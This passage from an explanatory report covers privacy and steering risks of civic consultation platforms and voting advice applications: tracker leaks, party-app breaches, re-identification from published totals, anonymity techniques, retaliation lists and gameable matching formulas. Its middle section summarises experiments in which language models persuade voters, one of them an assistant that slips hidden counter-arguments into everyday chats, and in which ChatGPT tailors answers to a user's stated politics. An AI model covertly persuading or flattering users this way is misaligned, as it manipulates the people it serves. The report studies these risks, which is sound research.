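MyDem0cracy called the danger theoretical and possibly small. The arithmetic shows that tracing is possible, but neither MyDem0cracy nor The Computational Democracy Project reports that anyone has identified a participant from a Polis file or tested how many rows an outsider could trace.

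### Trackers on the results page

Voting advice applications rarely publish individual answers, but their pages often run other companies' software, such as visitor statistics, advertising and chat tools. In *Leaky Democracy*, Heino, Rauti and colleagues (2024) tested 11 Finnish applications before the 2023 parliamentary election. They completed each questionnaire, opened the top recommended candidate's page and recorded what the browser sent to other companies.

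Seven of the 11 applications sent other companies the web address of the candidate's page, along with the user's IP address and device identifiers. The web address often included the candidate's name, and if it didn't, the company could open the page to find it. One application, on a job search site, sent this information to seven companies. None of the seven applications mentioned this in their privacy policies. The leaks did not include users' answers.

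People sometimes open the page of a candidate they dislike, so a single visit is weak evidence. But the applications recommend the best-matching candidates, and candidates' answers are public, so a company that sees several visits can reasonably guess the user's party and some of their opinions. If the user is logged in to Google or Facebook on the same device, the company can often attach a real name to that guess.

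*From Bytes to Booth* (Rauti, Heino and Puhtila, 2024) compared eight of these applications across two elections. In spring 2023, six of the eight sent the addresses of candidate pages to outside companies. The researchers counted 19 leaks, where a leak means one application sending an address to one company. By the 2024 presidential election, the total had fallen to five.

Between the two elections, the magazine Suomen Kuvalehti and other outlets reported the earlier findings, and a member of parliament demanded better protection. The researchers attribute much of the drop in leaks to this publicity, which is plausible, but they had also informed the operators and had no comparison group. Three applications stopped leaking altogether. A regional newspaper dropped the six services it had used but added a new one, and a broadcaster whose application had not leaked in 2023 added two. Half of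 the applications still leaked in 2024, though to fewer companies. The testers accepted all cookies, so people who refuse them may reveal less.

This is probably the easiest leak to fix. Operators can remove the outside software from these pages, and those who want visitor statistics can run the analysis on their own servers. Rauti and colleagues point out that checking for leaks takes little time and no special expertise.

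An operator could go further and compute the matches on the user's device. The site would send the candidates' answers to the browser, which would compare them with the user's answers without sending those back. A breach of the operator's database then couldn't expose the user's answers. However, researchers would lose the kind of data that Bachmann and colleagues used to study Smartvote, and this method wouldn't have prevented the Finnish leaks, which occurred after the matching, when the user opened a candidate's page. Polis can't work this way because it has to compare participants with one another.

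### Accounts and breaches

A party that lets members choose its candidates online has to know who those members are, so its platform usually holds names. Italy's Five Star Movement consulted its supporters through the platform Rousseau, which was breached in the summer of 2017. Privacy International's *The failures of the Five Star Movement’s Rousseau* reports that the Italian data-protection authority issued recommendations that December and opened an investigation in September 2018. According to Associated Press (2019), the authority fined the movement €32,000 in 2018 and the association that ran Rousseau €50,000 in April 2019.

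*First GDPR fine issued in Italy*, a summary of the 2019 decision by the law firm DLA Piper, reports the authority's finding that administrators shared accounts with wide powers, including access to data on political opinions. The system recorded their visits to only some pages and kept no record of what they did there. The authority also considered the measures for making online votes anonymous inadequate. DLA Piper doesn't report that any administrator looked up a member's vote, but with such incomplete records it would have been hard to prove that nobody had. Individual accounts and complete logs cost little and would deter staff who fear discovery, but they would not stop an outsider who copies the database.

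In Hungary, a leak from an opposition party's app made users' politics easy to guess even without their answers. The party, Tisza, had developed the app, TISZA Világ, for party primaries and for news about its events, according to Verfassungsblog's *Doxing Judges* (2025). Someone broke into the service in October 2025, and the data appeared online later that month. Have I Been Pwned's *TISZA Világ Data Breach* (2025) lists 198,500 e-mail addresses, along with names, phone numbers and home addresses, but no answers to political questions. After the leak, an interactive map let anyone search for users' homes.

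Some people whom newspapers named from the list said they had never used the app, so a leak may also give people the wrong political label. Tisza at first disputed that the data came directly from the app but later reported a breach to the data-protection authority, NAIH, according to Népszava's *Gyanúsítottként hallgatták ki Tuzson Bence korábbi államtitkárát* (2026). NAIH opened 725 cases about the breach in 2025 alone, according to its *Report on its activities in 2025* (2026).

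Both regulators faced accusations of bias. The Rousseau association pointed out that the Italian authority's president had been a lawmaker for a rival party. Telex's *Data protection authority shows up at Tisza party headquarters* (2025) reports that Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, called NAIH a "puppet organisation" when its officials came to the party's headquarters in December 2025.

In May 2026, NAIH fined the publisher Mediaworks 50 million forints (about €140,000) for sharing the leaked data, according to MLex's *Mediaworks Hungary fined for sharing personal data of 200,000 people* (2026). Zoltai (2026) reported in September, in *Kilenc tanút már meghallgatott a NAIH a Tisza Világ ügyében*, that NAIH was still hearing witnesses about the leak. The police had no suspect in the leak after a year of investigation, according to Portfolio.hu's *Egy éve nyomoznak a Tisza Világ adatszivárgás-ügyben,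 de gyanúsított továbbra sincs* (2026).

The surest protection against such a leak is to hold less data. A party needs to check who may vote in its primary, but it could delete home addresses and phone numbers afterwards. Few parties would willingly do this before an election, because they would lose a list of supporters to call and visit.

### Small groups in published totals

An organiser who publishes only totals withholds each person's row of answers, but a total still reveals individual answers if everyone in a group agrees. For example, if a report shows that all four participants from one street oppose a bypass, anyone who knows who those four are also knows their opinion.

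Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, measured this risk using ballots from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona. American ballots carry no names, but public voter files show who voted, where they live, and often whether they voted by post or in person. An outsider can therefore match a small group of ballots with a list of names. The researchers counted a voter as exposed if the results revealed with certainty how that person voted in at least one of about 60 contests.

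| What the county might publish | Voters exposed | Share of 2,089,563 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals for each precinct and method of voting | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every ballot, without names | 3,492 | 0.17% |

The risk falls quickly as groups grow. For a group of N voters choosing between two options, the expected number exposed is

N × (pᴺ + qᴺ)

where p and q are the chances that a voter picks the first or the second option. If the split is 70 to 30, a group of five has a 17 percent chance of being unanimous, so 0.85 of its members are exposed on average. In a group of 22, the average is below 0.01.

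Most of the exposed voters had cast rare types of ballots. Some had cast provisional ballots, for instance because their names were missing from the list at the polling station. Others could vote only in federal contests because they had not shown the proof of citizenship that Arizona requires for state elections. These ballots made up 0.6 percent of all ballots but 86 percent of those with an exposed vote.

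Votes can be exposed even when a group is not unanimous. If 19 of 20 neighbours vote for the same candidate, the one who didn't can tell from the published ballots how all the others voted. Publishing every ballot in Maricopa would have exposed the votes of another 2,798 people in this way, each to a single neighbour.

The low figure of 0.17 percent doesn't show that organisers can safely publish complete rows from a consultation. Kuriwaki and colleagues assumed that an outsider knows where and by what method people voted, but not which choices they made, whereas Ben's colleague knows nine of his answers and uses them to find the rest. However, Polis has no public list of participants, so an outsider usually can't match a unanimous group with names, unless the consultation takes place in a workplace, a club or a small village where everyone knows who took part.

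Many authorities hide results for small groups or merge them with others. Germany, for example, merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another. In Maricopa, hiding some details for groups of five voters or fewer would have reduced the number of exposed voters by 65 percent. Protecting every exposed voter would have required a threshold of 31 and affected more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk. For provisional ballots, the researchers suggest a simpler solution, which is to stop labelling them separately once officials have counted them.

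Hiding small groups fails if readers can work out the missing figures by subtraction, as they can when a council publishes the town's total and the results for every neighbourhood but one. Hiding small groups also conflicts with the purpose of opinion groups, which is partly to make minorities visible. With a threshold of 31, a town of 80 drivers and 20 cyclists would have to hide the cyclists.

### Adding noise

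Organisers can instead make every published number slightly wrong on purpose. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much random error, or noise, this takes. It limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

P(result with Ben's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Ben's data)

The same limit must also hold in reverse, and for every person and every possible result. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, including Ben can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about Ben from it, whatever else they know.

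Suppose the council wants to publish how many participants support the bypass. One person can change that count by at most one, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 2. The published count is within six of the true one 95 percent of the time. An error of six is two percentage points among 300 participants, which hardly matters, but 30 points in a group of 20, which could turn a majority into a minority.

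The number of statements causes a bigger problem. A participant who votes on 32 statements affects 32 counts, so protecting all those votes together to the same standard requires 32 times as much noise. The error could then reach about 190 people out of 300. More refined methods need less noise, but the amount still grows with the number of answers each person gives, and opinion mapping needs many answers from each person. Differential privacy therefore suits a national questionnaire with a million users much better than a local Polis conversation.

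Kuriwaki and colleagues consider differential privacy, the standard method, unsuitable for elections because it requires that no single person can greatly change the result, and a single vote can decide a close race. This objection is weaker for a consultation, where no seat depends on one vote. North Carolina adds undisclosed random numbers to some election results, and its election board warns that the candidate who appears to lead in the altered figures may not be the certified winner. Analysts could allow for the noise if they knew how the state generated it, but the state had not published its method.

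Adding noise or hiding figures does not protect people from the organiser, who still has the original answers, so that protection has to begin when people vote.

### Separating the vote from the voter

Loomio, an online tool that groups use to discuss and make decisions, offers polls that store votes separately from voters' identities. Loomio's *Anonymous voting* explains that one set of records shows who may vote and who has voted, while another holds the votes. No shared number connects the two, and neither stores the exact time of a vote. Nobody can see the results until the poll closes. Administrators therefore can't look up a member's vote in the application, which the Italian authority feared they could do on Rousseau.

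With this protection, participants can't change or withdraw a vote, because the software no longer links votes to voters. They can't attach reasons either, since their writing style or the details they mention might identify them. Loomio warns that its system doesn't protect against an operator who can inspect the database, backups or server logs, and that a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote.

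Separating every vote from its voter in this way would do more harm to opinion mapping. A platform could still count the supporters of each statement, but it couldn't tell which votes came from the same person, so it couldn't calculate correlations, find opinion groups or measure agreement across them. It could instead keep each person's votes together in a row and separate the whole row from the account. Polis could then form groups, but returning visitors couldn't add to their rows, and anyone who knew enough of a person's answers could still find that person's row.

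Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the operator. *CAnonize* (Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets eligible people respond anonymously, but only once per survey. Each person registers with an authority and receives a digital credential tied to a secret that only they know. When they respond to a survey, their device sends a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential for it, without revealing which one.

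The device also computes a tag from the secret and the survey's number. The same person produces the same tag each time they answer a survey, so the organiser can reject a second response. Their tag is different in every other survey, and nobody can link the tags to each other. The researchers proved that responses stay anonymous even if the authorities collude or the whole database leaks, provided a standard assumption in cryptography holds. In a prototype, submitting a response and processing it each took less than a tenth of a second.

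The Brave browser used an earlier system of this kind, Anonize, but later replaced it, partly because it required too much computation. In tests by Lonfils and colleagues, CAnonize sent about 90 percent less data than Anonize. But CAnonize doesn't hide IP addresses or the time of a response, so users who want to conceal those need a separate tool such as Tor. It also can't prevent the content of an answer from identifying the person who gave it. Someone who says they live in M6G and study political science may be identifiable from those details alone.

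### Anonymity, duplicate votes and outside checks

Organisers want participants to be anonymous, each person to count once, and outsiders to be able to check the results. Polis shows how hard it is to achieve all three. If people can vote without logging in, the software recognises them only by a cookie, a small file in their browser. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* acknowledges that someone can then vote an unlimited number of times by opening private browsing windows. An honest participant who switches from a phone to a laptop also counts as two people.

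Requiring people to log in with a social media account makes repeat voting harder, but leaves a record of who they are. An organiser who already has a list of participants can attach an identifier to each person's votes. This prevents duplicates, but participants are no longer anonymous to the organiser. As a compromise, the organiser can send a single-use link to each person on a mailing list, which Polis accepts once without asking for a name. Participants then have to trust that nobody recorded who received which link. CAnonize replaces that trust with a proof, but still needs an authority to register people and check that nobody registers under several names.

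CAnonize doesn't, however, let the public verify the final result. Lonfils and colleagues note that cryptographic voting systems can offer public verification along with secret ballots and one vote per person, but those systems typically assume a fixed list of voters and need special arrangements for counting. They are also designed for elections, which need only totals, whereas outsiders checking opinion groups need each participant's full set of votes, which is what makes participants traceable. Gelauff showed that the published groups were not reproducible, which was possible only because the organisers had released every vote.

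Published rows can also help people prove how they voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite research on elections where voters rank the candidates and can use an unusual ranking as a signature. On Polis, someone buying votes could assign each participant a particular combination of answers to ten unimportant statements, then look for those combinations in the published file.

An organiser could publish only the totals and give each participant's full set of answers to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The researchers could check the opinion groups, and a participant's colleagues could not search the data for that person's answers. The public would have to trust whoever chose the researchers, which may be acceptable in a consultation about a bypass but less so when a government is asking about its own record.

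## Whether a political profile makes people easier to influence or punish

Someone who has traced a row of answers to Ben could use it to choose the arguments most likely to change his mind, to discourage him from voting or taking part, or to punish him for his opinions. Most of the research is about persuasion, which is easy to test on paid survey participants. Nobody can run an experiment on retaliation, so the evidence for it comes from cases where a government or an employer used a list of names. Very little of the evidence on these harms comes from civic platforms.

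### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Much of the fear of tailored persuasion comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It had obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher whose personality quiz also collected data on the friends of people who took it. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million users. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, claimed in 2016 that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. An anxious voter might then see a gun-rights advertisement showing a burglar, while a voter who valued tradition would see one showing a father and son out hunting.

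Two investigations confirmed that the firm had misused data, but neither measured whether its advertisements changed anyone's vote. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived the people whose data it collected. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard, that its own staff had doubted their reliability, and that it may have exaggerated how much data it held on each American.

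Research on targeted advertising has had mixed results. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported that matching advertisements to Facebook users' personalities led to up to 50 percent more purchases. But the advertisements were for products such as cosmetics, and critics pointed out that Facebook's software had influenced who saw them, so the groups may not have been comparable. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, by Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), tested political messages. Choosing a message to suit each person clearly increased persuasion on only one of two policies, and using more than one fact about the person brought no further gain.

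### Tailored arguments from chatbots

Language models can write a different message for every voter, which few campaigns could afford to do by hand. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographic characteristics. They defend their study in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, but accept that better models or other methods might succeed. One explanation, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) attributes to Teeny and Matz, is that tailoring to a trait should not work on people who don't consider that trait important. For example, a message written for 45-year-old women may not mention anything a particular 45-year-old woman cares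 about.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two American experiments with about 3,700 people, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views. Some people were assigned to read a generic message from GPT-4, some to read a message tailored to their survey answers, and others to have a six-turn conversation with the model. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

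A debate experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Debating GPT-4 when it had these facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent, compared with debating a person who didn't have them. For example, if 30 in 100 people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating that person, about 44 would reach it after debating GPT-4 with the facts.

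That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating an AI. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported a significant difference here, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with the facts, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher, so the difference may be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

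The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had enough participants to detect small differences. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Personalised versions used each participant's initial rating and reasons for it, and some also used nine facts such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

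Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. But changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

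*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and that shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. In Poland, a version without personalisation had about the same effect on participants' choice of candidate, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

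| Study | Format | What the AI knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Political messages | Demographic characteristics | None found |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Answers from the start of the survey | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Ten-minute debate | Six facts, including political affiliation | 48.7% higher odds, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
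| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Conversation | Stated political preferences | No reliable difference in vote choice |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with personalised GPT-4 and 150 with the ordinary version, so their result is compatible with a gain as small as the one in the British study. The format probably matters too, because people reveal what they think in a conversation, and even a chatbot that starts without a profile can respond to that. More information can also make a model less persuasive if the model uses it badly. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised debater changed opinions less than a simple one (0.479 against 0.782 points on the answer scale), although the margins of error were wide.

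None of these experiments used answers from Polis or a voting advice application. Such answers might be more useful to a persuader than age and gender because they cover particular issues. But having people's exact views on the issue under discussion, and their reasons, made the British models only slightly more persuasive.

### Assistants that adapt to a user's politics

A chatbot may also adapt to someone's politics when nobody has told it to persuade them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republicans or Democrats, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They entered these as custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, or discussed them until ChatGPT stored them in its memory. In new conversations, they then asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked for three ways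 to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders if it had Republican instructions, and renewable energy and universal education if it had Democratic ones. Its answers about climate change and recent science differed little.

The researchers asked most of the questions only once per version, although ChatGPT's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. They also measured word overlap between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The two Republican versions, one using instructions and the other memory, scored 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic versions, so some of the differences were probably random. The researchers used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Answers that match a user's politics would be more likely to confirm their views than to change them.

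In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could use an assistant to change people's minds without their noticing. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's known view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

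The hidden arguments rarely reached people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 percent of the users in that group never saw basic income mentioned. Users who saw the arguments saw only brief remarks in conversations about something else. People with the slanted version were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could train a model to argue more forcefully, but that would be easier to notice.

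*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested part of a common fear, that an assistant will become more influential as it gets to know its user. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. The study was short and did not cover politics.

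### Small effects and close elections

Political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Small shifts can still decide a close election. If one side leads by 6,000 votes out of a million and a hidden campaign moves 10,000 voters, or one in a hundred, to the other side, the gap changes by 20,000 votes and the result is reversed. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of one percentage point from their hidden arguments when they treated support for a basic income as a vote, although that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

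If only a tenth of voters use the chatbot, 1,000 people switch and the leader still wins. The campaign would also have to avoid being noticed, and its opponents could do the same thing. In the British study, personalisation added 0.43 points to an average effect of about 9.4. If votes respond as opinions did in that study, perhaps 50 of the 1,000 people would have switched because the arguments were personal. Most of the danger from persuasive AI therefore does not depend on political profiles. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models were already more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

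A profile may be more valuable for deciding whom to approach. A campaign that knows who is undecided can avoid wasting conversations on committed supporters. Experiments that assign participants at random do not measure this advantage, so they may underestimate how useful a list of residents' answers is to a party.

### Being shown a match or a group

The best evidence on civic platforms comes from voting advice applications, which give their users a political result. Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz (2021) combined 22 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*. Users were more likely to say they had voted, and many reported that the tool had affected their choice. But people who seek out these tools are often already more interested in politics, and the effects were weaker in studies with stricter designs.

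For *The Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention* (2019), Joëlle Pianzola and colleagues randomly invited people to use Smartvote before the 2011 Swiss election. Using it strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already preferred and increased the number of parties they would consider. These results do not suggest that an accurate match pushes people away from their own views.

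A false match may be more dangerous. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Lars Hall, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave Swedish voters a questionnaire on issues that divided the left from the right, then secretly changed some of the answers so that the total score put each person in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent accepted the false score. Afterwards, 48 percent were willing to consider switching sides. Participants had explained the changed answers aloud to the researchers, which may have made the new views feel like their own. The researchers did not check how participants eventually voted.

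No comparable experiment exists for opinion groups, so the evidence is indirect. In a 1971 experiment, Henri Tajfel and colleagues assigned schoolboys to groups at random but told them the groups were based on their taste in paintings. The boys gave more money to anonymous members of their own group. Groups that software draws arbitrarily could have a similar effect.

Other research suggests that an opinion map might reduce division if it corrects false beliefs. Douglas Ahler found in *Self-Fulfilling Misperceptions of Public Polarization* (2014) that Californians thought both liberals and conservatives were more extreme than those groups really were. In an experiment with a separate online sample, people who learned the true average positions later gave answers 8 to 13 percent more moderate. Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra reported in 2016 that news coverage of a divided public also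 made people's positions more moderate, but made them dislike the other party more. An opinion map could therefore bring participants' opinions closer while making them more hostile to each other. An organiser could test this by hiding the map from a random half of participants.

### Discouragement from voting and taking part

A campaign may prefer that people it cannot win over do not vote. In 2020, Channel 4 News reported that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign listed 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The campaign's digital director had previously denied targeting African Americans. Nobody has established how many people did not vote because of the campaign's messages.

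The best experiment suggests that ordinary advertising has little power to keep people from voting. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump in 2020. Using predictions of each voter's politics, they estimated that it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump, though the decrease alone could easily be due to chance. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, talking to a chatbot for the opposing candidate did not make people say they were less likely to vote, but these chatbots were told to be polite and factual. A campaign that wanted to keep people from voting could lie about polling dates or threaten voters.

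People may also withdraw without receiving any message, because they feel watched. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some Americans that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made people who thought they were in the minority less willing to speak, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. Interviewees in *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, a study in Indonesia, said they would not feel free to use social media if AI could guess their politics from it. They were reacting to a prototype, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do.

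In *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2013), Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and colleagues sent registered Americans letters explaining that their votes were secret. Turnout rose by more than three percentage points among people with no record of voting, but did not change among those who had voted before. Being watched can also raise turnout. In an earlier experiment, Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent people a list showing whether they and their neighbours had voted, and promised an updated list after the election. This raised turnout by about eight percentage points. The list showed only whether people had voted, whereas the doubts about secrecy concerned how they had voted.

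A consultation usually records both who takes part and how they answer. Publishing participants' names may encourage more people to join in, but people with unpopular views may stay away or vote with the majority if their answers might be exposed. The published opinion groups would then make the town look more united than it is. None of these studies took place on a civic platform, but an organiser could test the effect on one by telling a random half of invitees that their votes will appear in a public file without names, then comparing how many people in each half take part and how they vote.

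### Retaliation

The clearest measurement of retaliation comes from the Venezuelan list of people who had petitioned to remove President Chávez. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues matched this list with household surveys. After the list's release, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. In 2018, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that a public body had ended the contracts of three women because they had signed the petition.

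A fall of 1.3 points means that about 13 in every 1,000 people on the list were out of work who would otherwise have had a job. The list covered several million people, so tens of thousands may have been affected. The effects in the persuasion experiments sound similarly modest, and a small average shift in opinion may also be spread thinly over many people or concentrated in a few. But losing a job over a petition seriously harms that person, even if hardly anyone else on the list is affected, while someone who changes their mind about a policy can change it back.

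Private employers have kept such lists too. In 2009, Britain's Information Commissioner seized the files of the Consulting Association, which had records on more than 3,000 construction workers, including their union activity and political views. More than 40 firms had used the association to check job applicants. Sometimes the pressure comes from the public. In 2014, Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after protests over his $1,000 donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage. California's disclosure rules had made the donation public. Many of the protesters saw their objections as fair criticism of an organisation's leader.

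These lists recorded petitions, donations and political activity, not answers to a questionnaire. The data leaked from the Hungarian party Tisza's app are more similar to such answers, but did not include any. There is no well-documented case of an employer or a state punishing people for their answers on Polis or a voting advice application. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims may never learn why they were turned down for a job. The British construction workers, for example, did not know the files existed, so they could not challenge their contents.

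Retaliation requires much less accuracy than persuasion. A campaign gains little from a profile that is wrong about half the people it contacts. An employer with plenty of applicants, however, can reject everyone whom software labels a troublemaker and lose very little when the label is wrong, even though the wrongly labeled applicants lose as much as the correctly labeled ones.

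## Whether organisers and outsiders can steer the results

Someone might be able to change the result of a traffic consultation without persuading or punishing any participant, by choosing the questions, changing the formula, hiding some statements or voting several times. Most of the evidence on such steering comes from simulations with real data, not from proven fraud. The same studies show that a design choice made in good faith can favour one side as much as one meant to steer the result.

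### How a matching formula favours moderate answers

On most of its questions, Smartvote gives "no" the value 0, "rather no" 25, "rather yes" 75 and "yes" 100. It then calculates the distance between a voter and each candidate:

distance = √( Σ [w × (v − c)]² )

Here v is the voter's answer to a question, c is the candidate's answer, and w is the weight the voter gave the question (½, 1 or 2). The sum covers all the questions the voter answered, and the candidates with the smallest distances come first. Suppose a voter says "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and two candidates favour "yes" on both, one firmly and one weakly.

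| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Smartvote's distance | Plain sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 100 | 0 | | |
| Firm candidate | 100 | 100 | √(0² + 100²) = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Soft candidate | 75 | 75 | √(25² + 75²) ≈ 79 | 25 + 75 = 100 |

Smartvote ranks the soft candidate higher, although both candidates take the same side on each question. It squares the differences between answers, which makes one large difference count for more than several small ones, so candidates do well if they are never very far from anyone. Wahl-O-Mat's formula adds up the differences without squaring them, so it treats the two candidates as equally close.

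A voter may have good reason to prefer the candidate who answers "rather yes", since that can signal a willingness to compromise. But a candidate who would vote "yes" in parliament whichever answer they give can gain the same advantage by sounding less certain.

Squaring also affects the weights, so a question with a weight of 2 counts four times as much as an ordinary one. Smartvote lists the weights on its website but does not show them next to the questions, so many voters probably don't realise this.

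### Eleven weaknesses in Smartvote

In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used Smartvote's data from the 2019 and 2023 elections to estimate how much candidates, the operator or the question writers could gain by manipulating the platform. They found 11 vulnerabilities and measured a party's visibility, meaning its share of the places at the top of voters' recommendations (36 places per voter in Zurich).

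They consider softening answers the most dangerous tactic. If all of one party's candidates changed every "yes" to "rather yes" and every "no" to "rather no", the party's visibility could rise by up to 248 percent. This requires no data about voters and is hard to detect, because the candidates stay on the same side of every question. The estimate assumes that the other parties keep answering as before. If every party softened its answers, much of the gain would presumably cancel out.

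A biased choice of questions could raise a party's visibility by up to 261 percent. In the canton of St. Gallen, cutting the questionnaire to the 12 questions that suited the Greens best would have raised their visibility by 120 percent. Anyone who wanted to do this would have to know in advance how voters and candidates were likely to answer, and get the questions past the people who review them. For the 2019 election, Smartvote's team started from more than 1,500 proposed questions, and outside experts and selected users checked the draft.

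An operator could raise a party's visibility by up to 105 percent by changing the matching method. With Smartvote's formula, candidates from the Centre party filled 21.9 percent of the top places in 2023. They would have filled 19.7 percent with a plain sum of differences and 16.1 percent with a simple count of identical answers. The right-wing Swiss People's Party's share would have risen from 6.4 percent to 7.3 and 8.3 percent respectively. Smartvote also lists tied candidates alphabetically by last name, which helps some of them considerably, presumably unintentionally.

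These figures are all best cases from simulations, and the study does not report that anyone has manipulated Smartvote. It does show that the platform favours moderate answers even when everyone answers honestly.

Berdoz and colleagues propose nine measures of robustness and accuracy for comparing matching methods. These measures include how far a method's results for each party differ from those of other methods, how evenly it spreads recommendations among candidates, and how often it recommends candidates who disagree with the voter on questions the voter marked as important. Three others are described below.

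| Matching method | Used by | Average change in visibility if a party softens its answers | Average change if it hardens them | Voters whose top list is from their preferred party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | Smartvote | +207% | −71% | 41.0% |
| Plain sum of differences | Wahl-O-Mat | +46% | −50% | 41.8% |
| Count of identical answers | StemWijzer | −36% | −4% | 35.7% |
| Angle between answers | none listed | −27% | −13% | 40.2% |

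The angle method compares which side people take across all the questions and gives less weight to how strongly they take it. Berdoz and colleagues recommend either this method or the plain sum, since both reduce the gain from softening answers with little or no loss of accuracy. The last column is an imperfect standard, because voters use these tools partly to discover parties they had not considered.

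Their other proposals include allowing candidates only "yes" or "no" while voters keep the finer scale, and showing how far each candidate's answers are from the party's average. They would also limit how many candidates from one party a voter sees, because parties with many candidates for their size get more than their share of recommendations. None of these changes has been tested extensively, although Politools, the nonprofit that runs Smartvote, was reviewing some of them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists which rules a matching method should satisfy as an open problem.

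### What a Polis organiser controls

A Polis organiser influences the result before anyone votes, by deciding whom to invite and which statements to start with. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements. Opening statements made up about 18 percent of all statements in a typical conversation by the time it closed. In 61 percent of conversations, the organiser added more while voting was under way.

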